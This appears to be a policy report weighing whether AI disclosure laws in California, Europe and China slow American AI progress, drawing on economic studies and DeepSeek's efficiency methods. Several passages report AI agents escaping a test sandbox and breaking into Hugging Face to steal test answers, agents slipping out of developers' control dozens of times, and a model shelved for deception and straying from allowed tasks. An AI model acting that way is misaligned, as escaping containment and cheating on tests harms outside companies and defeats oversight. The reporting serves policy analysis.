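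The cost of French labor duties grows with the firm, whereas a safety report costs roughly the same whatever the developer's profit. A company that already has to write one therefore faces no extra reporting cost if it invents more. The highest cost forecast for New York's original bill was $1.11 million for the first year, which would equal a 2.6 percent tax on profit only for a company with an annual profit of about $43 million. A developer just below the $500 million revenue threshold has some reason to stay there, but it would lose more by giving up growth than it would save by avoiding a cost of that size.

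### Europe's data protection law

Critics of regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It demands much more of companies than the American AI statutes do. Companies generally need consent to collect personal data, must let people see, correct and delete it, and risk fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the US change from the EU change to remove changes common to both. The paper's first version, covering July 2017 to September 2018, found that the number of deals per week in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States.

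In the published version, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, monthly deals fell by 26.1 percent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and about 30 percent for those up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months, though some lasted into the next six. The economists suggested that uncertainty about enforcement had made some investors hesitate.

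The United States is an imperfect comparison group. American companies with European users also had to comply, which would make the measured effect too small. Money that left Europe may also have gone to American companies, which would make the measured effect too large. For example, if each region starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe loses 10 percent of its deals but ends up 18 percent below the American total (90 versus 110). A drop in funding deals also may not mean an equal drop in inventions, since investors may have dropped the weakest projects first.

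*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in European industries with high exposure to data rules, relative to less exposed industries and to the United States. This bears more directly on competitiveness than the other GDPR results because it shows foreign capital withdrawing from the regulated region. It doesn't show where the money went, or whether European companies fell behind technically as a result.

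*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect and that launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so many of the apps that were never launched would probably have become popular. The study estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

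Janßen and colleagues' study of GDPR has no real comparison group. The law applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the researchers found few apps that it left untouched. They mostly compared the app store before and after the law, and something else also happened during that period.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 the company announced technical requirements that outdated apps would fail, and it was also acting against apps without a privacy policy. The number of apps began to drop almost two months before GDPR took effect, with 116,654 disappearing in one day. There was no comparable drop in Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps.

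Their objection undermines the figure for disappearing apps more than the figure for launches. Janßen and colleagues show that launches fell by about half in both stores, which a purge by Google alone can't explain. Their survey of 650 German developers also points to a real but smaller effect on existing apps. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

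### The Porter hypothesis

Some economists argue that regulation can make firms more competitive. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovations whose savings can exceed the cost of compliance, an idea now known as the Porter hypothesis. He and Claas van der Linde developed it in 1995, reasoning that pollution is often wasted material or energy and that managers overlook ways to reduce it until they have to comply with a rule. A country that regulates early may also give its companies a head start in products that other countries will later demand.

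Critics usually object that profit-seeking companies shouldn't need a regulator to show them how to save money. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information and miss many opportunities.

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer distinguished a weak version of the Porter hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, and the strong version adds that this innovation more than pays for the regulation. Their study of American manufacturing found that research spending rose after compliance costs did, but it found little evidence of a link between those costs and patent applications, as Jia and colleagues note.

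*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, reviewed later studies of trade, plant location, employment, productivity and innovation. Countries that adopted ambitious rules first suffered small but statistically significant losses in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearness to customers, the quality of local workers and other such factors had much more influence on trade and investment. Regulation led to more invention in clean technologies, which supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. But the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs, which counts against the strong version.

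These studies of environmental rules are useful because the rules bind domestic companies but not their foreign competitors. Small effects under such rules are evidence that a unilateral burden does not always drive business abroad. However, governments often soften environmental rules for the industries most exposed to foreign competition, so the measured losses may be smaller than the full rules would cause. The comparison with AI is also limited because moving a steel plant takes years, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months.

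The review gives little support to one SB 53 supporter's claim that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. It is more plausible that having to publish safety tests gives companies a reason to develop better ones, much as emissions limits give companies a reason to develop cleaner equipment. Better tests could prevent costly failures, but they wouldn't necessarily make the next model more capable or speed up its development.

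### History in the California report

Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) influenced the disclosure law that followed. The group drew on historical cases, including tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet.

Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and hid the danger from the public for decades. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. The group concluded from such cases that governments should require companies to publish information about risks and should have outsiders check it. The internet's designers paid little attention to security at first, and their early choices proved hard to reverse. The group took this as a reason to think about governance before a technology becomes entrenched.

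The tobacco and oil cases are good evidence that a company may conceal a danger it understands better than anyone else, but they have almost no bearing on competitiveness. The group did not estimate whether disclosure would have put American cigarette makers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and lower cigarette sales would have been a benefit of disclosure anyway. The group also had no comparison cases in which a government required disclosure, companies bore the cost and the public learned nothing important.

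The internet case could support either side of the debate over regulation. American companies came to dominate the internet under light rules, but they also had a large home market, plentiful venture capital and years of government-funded research, so their success doesn't show that a duty to report security failures would have held them back.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The frontier laws mostly cover a kind of company that these studies leave out. Breuer and colleagues found harm among small firms, and the GDPR studies found it mainly among new ventures and app developers. Smaller AI companies are largely exempt from the frontier laws and can read what the large ones publish, so lasting harm to start-ups is less likely. If disclosure redistributes innovation at all, it may favor small companies, the opposite of what happened in Europe. There is less reason for confidence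 about the American lead, because it depends on the few companies that do have to report.

The effect of a disclosure mandate also depends on what companies must reveal. The financial accounts that European companies had to publish hurt innovators by exposing their profits, which showed competitors which markets to enter. A safety framework reveals little about which products make money. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are more sensitive, because they may describe models that rivals don't yet know about. Leaking those summaries would be closer to the European case than publishing any of the documents developers are required to make public.

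The most encouraging result in the European study, that total innovation spending in the industry did not fall, is less reassuring when rivals are foreign. The average firm in the study made only about 2 percent of its sales abroad, so the firms that learned from its accounts, and whose gains helped keep total spending from falling, were mostly in the same country. If Chinese developers learned something valuable from American disclosures, China would gain at the expense of the United States. Breuer and colleagues did not measure spillovers between countries, so their finding on total spending is not enough to show what would happen in AI. The risk depends on whether the disclosures contain anything that Chinese developers couldn't already get by testing or distilling American models.

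GDPR is a poor guide to the cost of a reporting rule because it changed how companies could earn money. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had declined. SB 53 doesn't restrict what data a company may train on or what it may sell. Investors' uncertainty could recur, because American developers will soon answer to three states, much as companies in Europe answered to national authorities that might interpret one law differently. But the frontier laws cover far fewer companies and carry much smaller fines, so investors have less to fear from an unexpected ruling.

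None of these studies measured a race between two countries or reported a result in months, but the French estimate can indicate scale. If a law slowed American AI developers by 5.7 percent, their lead would shrink by about 1.4 months over two years, nearly a third of the 4.4-month lead that Epoch's index showed in July 2026. Reporting would slow a frontier developer that much only if it were about as burdensome as the French model assumes labor law is for firms with 50 or more employees, and the hour estimates are far below that level. The 26 percent fall in European venture deals can't be converted into months because those deals finance new companies rather than established developers.

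## Experience with AI disclosure rules in force in the United States, Europe and China

AI disclosure rules have now been in force long enough to provide some direct evidence of their effects. China has required filings for public generative AI services since August 2023, the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that SB 53 delayed one of its models, and Anthropic's models improved faster in the law's first year than before it. This is good evidence against a large slowdown, but weaker evidence about the effects of stricter rules, because SB 53 has so far required little of anyone.

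### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a safety framework written for the act, SB 53, about two weeks before it took effect. OpenAI published its own in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. Both companies kept their older, voluntary safety policies alongside the new documents. Having two documents makes compliance easier, because a company can limit the enforceable one to promises it is sure of keeping. But the law becomes less useful if the more ambitious promises stay in the voluntary policy.

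The first public dispute over compliance with California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm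 nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI did not hold the model back, so the immediate effect was a public argument over one passage of its framework. The dispute could still slow later releases if lawyers insist on clarifying such wording before a launch, though a company can do that easily by rewriting its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

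California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential channel for incident reports and for summaries of risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and legislators may see redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, Cal OES must report on incidents to the governor and the Legislature each year, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

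### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident rule faced its first major test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the AI agents, which act on their own using software tools, to a closed environment. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

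A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury or worse, which left only the category for models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena thought it debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and harder still to establish that the attack showed materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably would not have required a report either.

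The rule therefore cost OpenAI nothing in this case and gave the state no information. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. It later let outside researchers investigate, but they agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A wider reporting rule would give officials more information without necessarily costing much more. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little beyond the date of an incident and a brief summary. They suggest that a company could send a short notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the problem.

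They also favor periodic reports on unreleased models over assessments tied to a launch, because companies may rush an assessment to meet a launch deadline. Periodic reports would also be less likely to delay a release.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a demand for OpenAI's records and said that the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI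 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to stop them. Such orders could constrain OpenAI's testing far more than a fine under SB 53 would. Bonta could have brought the case even if SB 53 had never passed, so we shouldn't attribute its burdens to the transparency law. Still, mandatory publication gives prosecutors more statements to compare with a company's conduct.

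The attack has also changed what companies and officials want. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that go much further, including state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

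Opponents who worried that mild rules would grow into strict ones can fairly cite these recommendations as evidence. But the governor's office justified the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and those incidents would have created pressure for rules even without SB 53. Some skeptics of regulation still accept disclosure requirements. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

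### Progress before and after January 2026

The best available measurement suggests that American developers' progress sped up in 2026, when it should have slowed if SB 53 had held them back substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, before the law took effect. The American frontier was also above its earlier trend on Epoch's index in November.

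This doesn't mean that the law caused the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI helping with the research. To isolate the effect of the law, we would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. If the law slowed development by a fraction s and the observed pace was twice the old one, then

pace without the law = 2 / (1 − s)

in multiples of the old pace. The table applies this to several possible slowdowns, including the two that would eliminate a lead of 4.4 or eight months in two years.

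| Slowdown caused by the law | Pace without the law, relative to the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.02 |
| 5 percent | 2.11 |
| 18 percent (eliminates a 4.4-month lead) | 2.44 |
| 33 percent (eliminates an eight-month lead) | 3.00 |

If the law had slowed Anthropic by a third, the company's pace would have tripled without a reporting requirement. That is hard to believe, because the law mainly requires documents that Anthropic was already writing. But a small slowdown, such as from 2.02 to 2.00, would be impossible to detect. If "about twice" could mean anything from 1.8 to 2.2 times, even a 10 percent slowdown could go undetected.

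There is no good comparison group for judging SB 53's effect. The law covered every large American frontier developer from the same day. Chinese developers were outside it in practice, but they also had fewer chips and could learn from American models. Among the Chinese models dated against Epoch's index, the lag rose from 6.7 months in November 2025 to 8.6 in April 2026, then fell to 4.4 in July. The law did not change between April and July, so other causes can evidently change the lag by several months.

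METR's estimate also covers only one company, and it measures the pace of improvement, which could stay the same even if a law made each release two weeks late. When models improve twice as fast, the same two-week delay deprives customers of twice as much capability. Rapid progress is therefore compatible with some harm from the law, but not with the large slowdown that opponents predicted from "overregulation".

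### Delays that developers choose

Companies' own safety decisions have caused longer visible delays than any disclosure filing. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

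If the canceled model would have appeared a month before its replacement, canceling it delayed the public frontier by about a month. That equals a continuous slowdown of about 4 percent over two years. The US lead shrank by less than a month if OpenAI's researchers kept working at full speed.

The Next Web reports that in August OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller work continued. Interrupting training sets a developer back more than a late launch does, because the next model may start later as well. OpenAI accepted this delay without any order from California.

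Published frameworks could make such delays more likely. Before SB 53, a company whose model failed the company's own safety test could release it anyway and face only criticism. Now the company risks a fine, employees have legal protection when they report the breach to the attorney general, and outsiders can compare the release report with the published promises. A framework also gives safety staff a written commitment to cite when colleagues want to launch on schedule.

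There is little evidence that this happens. OpenAI attributed the Astra decision to its own standards, and Reuters did not connect it to SB 53. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and a state investigation also gave the company other reasons to be cautious. In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous framework in the way that let it proceed. The legal duty could even weaken safety commitments, since a company that fears a fine can write a vaguer framework.

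Supporters of transparency laws have to accept part of this argument. If a published framework changes what companies do, some models will come out later, and the law's burden will go beyond the hours spent writing reports. Whether a delay is justified depends on how dangerous the model was. It is easier to defend delaying a model that escapes its test environment and attacks other companies than delaying one because a lawyer is unsure about a sentence.

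### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 may not apply to many of the models it was meant to cover. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could easily have thought the models were above the threshold.

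SB 53 applies its threshold of 10^26 operations to each model separately. A developer with at least one model above the threshold must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But it has to publish a release report only for a new frontier model, and an incident is reportable only if it involves a frontier model. A company could remain a large frontier developer while most of its releases needed no report. A company with no model above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

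The law's coverage has been uncertain. Brookings wrote that no current model met the threshold, but also counted roughly five to eight companies under the law's jurisdiction. Developers can remove some of this uncertainty by treating every major release as covered, and many publish system cards anyway. But the information then depends again on developers' goodwill, which the law was supposed to replace.

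If most releases fell below SB 53's threshold, the law did not require reports on them. That would weaken one of the best arguments that the law is harmless, because rapid progress in 2026 would be little evidence of how a rule covering every release would affect developers. It would also weaken the claim that SB 53 as written hurts US competitiveness, because a requirement can't delay a model it doesn't apply to.

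Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more models, probably including some Chinese ones, but more efficient algorithms would eventually let developers get below that threshold too. Legislators could instead define coverage by a company's spending on AI, as the FRONTIER Act may do. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company's total spending would include the experiments that a count of one model's training operations leaves out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of covered companies among the design decisions that California still has to make, along with how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These decisions could change the law's burden considerably.

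### What disclosures reveal to rivals

Documents published under SB 53 or offered to satisfy it reveal little about how to build a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), for example, says that the model combines the coding ability of one earlier model with the reasoning of another, and that OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology but not in AI self-improvement. A Chinese competitor learns roughly what the model can do, which it could also find out by using the model, but not how to train it.

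More detailed evidence would be more valuable to a rival, and companies have protected it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of research acceleration, saying the material could help other developers speed up. METR was an invited evaluator, not a California regulator, but JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

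Redaction limits leaks but leaves the public knowing less. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outside auditor who sees the full version is more useful when a developer can withhold the evidence behind a claim. But audits expose secrets to more people, even if those people are barred from publishing what they see.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, comes closer to exposing the know-how that companies want to keep secret. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law has no compute or revenue threshold and, unlike SB 53, no general permission to redact trade secrets.

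On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public. The concern is reasonable in principle, because choosing, cleaning and mixing data are among the main ways one developer gets a better model than another from the same compute.

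In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that it used unusual data or cleaning methods that the law would force it to reveal. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, but it does show how hard it is to prove that a general summary gives away a secret. A developer can probably say that it used public web pages, licensed books and synthetic data (text or images made by another model) without helping DeepSeek very much. The disclosure would help DeepSeek more if officials interpreted "high-level summary" to mean a list of datasets with the proportions of each.

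### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied broader duties to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers offering these models in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

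Europe's lower threshold means its rules may cover frontier Claude models that California's don't. The potential fines are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

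Most leading American developers signed the code of practice, the voluntary guide to complying with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the summer of 2025, as did France's Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's initial list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

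In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI also asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI 2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the EU's general-purpose model rules as the closest existing match to SB 53. A company that sells in Europe must therefore do much of the work California requires anyway, so repealing SB 53 would save it less than the total cost of its California filings.

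This overlap also complicates the before-and-after comparison. Anthropic and its main American competitors had already been subject to the European rules for five months when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Their rapid progress in 2026 took place under both sets of rules, which makes a large combined effect less likely but doesn't let us isolate the effect of California's law.

No developer seems to have blamed the general-purpose model duties for delaying a frontier model. European users have waited for AI products before, mainly because of other laws. Google launched its Bard chatbot first in the United States and Britain and brought it to the EU nearly four months later, in July 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta paused its AI assistant's European launch in June 2024 over the use of people's posts for training and introduced a limited version the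 following March.

These delays hurt European customers but hardly affect competition between American and Chinese developers. Google and Meta could sell or test their products elsewhere and continue their research in the meantime. A delay required by California or Congress could do more harm because it would affect a developer's home market, where a new model earns much of its early revenue.

### What a Chinese developer must file

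China regulates the public launch of generative AI more heavily than California does. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, so a developer can train a model without asking permission. However, the developer must go through a regulatory process to offer a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

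1. **Security assessment.** The developer checks its training data and tests the model's answers. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In sample tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5 percent on a list of questions it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.
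2. **Filing and review.** The developer sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also submits its user agreement, rules for labeling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials can test the model themselves before they pass the file to the national office, which decides whether to accept it.
3. **Algorithm registration.** In a separate filing, the developer describes the type of algorithm, what the service uses it for and how the company has assessed its risks. The rules allow this registration up to ten working days after the service starts.
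4. **Content labeling.** Since September 1, 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video in specified cases, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The developer has to build this into the product before launch, and it continues to apply afterwards.

The review in the second step amounts to pre-release approval for a public service, and SB 53 has no comparable requirement. The table lists the main differences.

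| | California SB 53 | EU general-purpose model duties | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under them | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties generally above 10^25 operations | Offering a public service in mainland China that can influence opinion |
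| Main concern | Catastrophic risk | Documentation, copyright and systemic risk | Political and other content, data and discrimination |
| Routine approval before launch | No | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the safety tests | The developer | The developer, under EU law and guidance | Largely the state |

The Chinese tests differ from California's rules in purpose as well as burden. The first category of risk in the technical document is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A model could pass by refusing political questions and still be able to help with a cyberattack. California requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't tell them what a chatbot may say about politics.

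Enforcement in China is uneven. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so approval was not limited to a few companies. Waiting times in Abiri's examples range from weeks to about six months. Provincial offices handle the first review, so speed and strictness can vary by province. In a campaign that began in April 2025, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which had skipped the required filing.

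The review also seems to burden companies most when they launch their first public service. DeepSeek offered its V3 model to the public on December 26, 2024, and its R1 model on January 20, 2025, too soon afterward for a separate review lasting several months. The rules also don't clearly require approval to publish a model's weights or sell access abroad, both important ways for Chinese developers to reach users.

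Chinese companies came within several months of the American frontier under heavier rules than any American state has imposed. This doesn't show that pre-release approval would be harmless in the United States. A Chinese company can prepare a content filter while its researchers train the next model. By contrast, the power proposed in the Senate to block unsafe models would concern dangerous capabilities, and an adverse finding could require changes to the model itself.

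## Case evidence on how Chinese developers coped with scarce chips

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less compute, and DeepSeek has published the most detail about how it did so. Its engineers made real efficiency gains, some in direct response to a handicap that the export controls created. But most of its methods would appeal to any developer, the company started with a large stock of good chips, and there are signs that it used restricted chips for its 2026 models.

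### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this breakdown:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

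In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens long. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. All three stages together would occupy the 2,048 chips for about 57 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), puts the compute at about 250 billion operations per token. Pre-training therefore took roughly 3.7 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the threshold in the American state laws.

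The well-known $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 model estimates the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run, at an assumed price. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, and DeepSeek's cost table has no line for developing the R1-series model whose reasoning the company used in V3's post-training.

The company's total spending was far higher. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. If so, V3's cluster was about 4 percent of their Hopper chips. (CSIS also writes that the $5.6 million excludes post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes it.)

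### How V3 saves compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and a quick calculation picks the eight best suited to each token. One further expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. It needs 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3.

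Compressed attention memory mainly saves space. While generating text, a model uses stored numbers about every earlier token, and in long texts these numbers fill the chip's memory. V3 stores and uses a much shorter list. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes for V3 and 52 for Llama, so a chip running V3 can serve more users at once.

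DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. The risk is rounding error, because an 8-bit format covers a narrow range and one unusually large value can make many others round to almost nothing. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value distorts only its own group. They also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

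DeepSeek's custom communication code reduces the time chips spend waiting for data. Mixture-of-experts models make these delays worse because their experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. In V3, the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. The code lets them calculate on one batch of text while data from another is in transit, which at best halves the total time if the two tasks take equally long. The engineers also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for moving data.

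### Which savings answer the controls

The H800's main handicap is its slower connection to other chips in the same server. DeepSeek's clearest response was to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each calculation among several chips and requires them to exchange data constantly. Zhao and colleagues explain that the technique was inefficient over the slower connection. DeepSeek also gave each server eight fast network cards to compensate.

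Its other methods have a weaker connection to the controls, as the table shows.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Connection to the H800's handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | None; it increases traffic between chips |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory when running the model | None |
| 8-bit training | Calculation time and memory | Partial; smaller numbers also reduce traffic |
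| Overlapping calculation and communication | Waiting time | Partial; H100 clusters have to wait too |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Indirect |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic within a server | Direct |

The four-server limit would also benefit a developer with H100s, because it reduces traffic between servers, which travels over a separate network that was no slower for H800s than for H100s. The limit was therefore not a direct response to the H800's limitations.

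The timing also suggests that some methods did not originate in scarcity. The V3 report compares its design with GShard, a mixture-of-experts system that Google researchers published before the first broad controls. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also cared about efficient computing for years because its trading profits depended on speed. V3 is good evidence that controls redirected some engineering effort, but the savings most clearly due to them are a small part of the total.

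### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's 2026 models

DeepSeek kept improving efficiency in its next generation of models. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives 9.7 × 10^24 training operations, about three times V3's total by the same rule. The largest savings come with long texts. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and a tenth of the attention memory of its predecessor, V3.2.

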